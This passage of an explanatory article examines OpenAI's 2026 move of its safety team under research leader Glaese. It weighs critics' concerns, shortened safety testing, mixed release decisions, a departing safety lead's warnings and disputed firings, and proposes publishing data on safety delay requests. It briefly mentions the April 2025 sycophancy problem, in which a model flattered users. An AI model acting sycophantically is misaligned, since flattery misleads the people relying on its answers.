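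According to The Next Web, critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Glaese is now responsible both for making progress in research and for finding reasons to slow it down. If two executives held those jobs and disagreed, they would have to take the dispute to a superior, who would hear both sides. A single executive can settle the conflict alone, without anyone else learning of it. Putting the head of alignment in charge offers some protection because she has spent time on the dangers, but this depends on her judgement and would not bind her successor.

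A separate safety organisation did not reliably slow OpenAI down either. It failed to prevent the sycophancy problem in April 2025. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Obsolete. OpenAI responded by pointing to its updated framework for severe risks. The Next Web counts the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has placed safety under a research leader, so the structure may change again before anyone can judge it.

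Results since July are mixed. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models in August, it trusted evidence from real users over a warning from its tests, much as it had in April 2025, though this time it published the lower scores. GPT-6 Astra did better in September. The tests predate the merger, and OpenAI trained some of these models at least partly under the old structure, so neither result is much evidence about the new one.

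Changing who reports to whom may matter less than how people behave under pressure. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, after three and a half years. He wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson worked on 12 launches, so he was well placed to see how the company turns test results into release decisions. But his criticism is about care in general, which makes it weaker evidence about how OpenAI treats users in distress.

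A culture of caution also depends on whether employees feel able to object. Three workers whom OpenAI had fired said that month that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). As with Beiermeister's dismissal, outsiders can't tell who is right. But a merged organisation relies more on internal objections than a separate one does, because it has fewer formal points where someone outside research must approve a model.

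The merger also leaves out much of the wellbeing work. Glaese's new role covers research and safety, while advertisements, adult content, the age-prediction threshold and the wording of parental alerts are largely product decisions. Safety researchers who join a project early can influence how a model talks to a teenager, but they may have no say in whether a feature aimed at raising daily use goes ahead.

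OpenAI could make the new structure easier to judge by publishing how often safety staff asked for a delay or a change before a launch, and the outcomes, for the years before and after July 2026. It could list requests about wellbeing and catastrophic risk separately without revealing anything about unreleased models. If managers granted a smaller share of requests after the change, that would suggest safety staff had lost influence. A fall in the number of requests might only mean that staff joined projects earlier and solved problems before they needed a delay.
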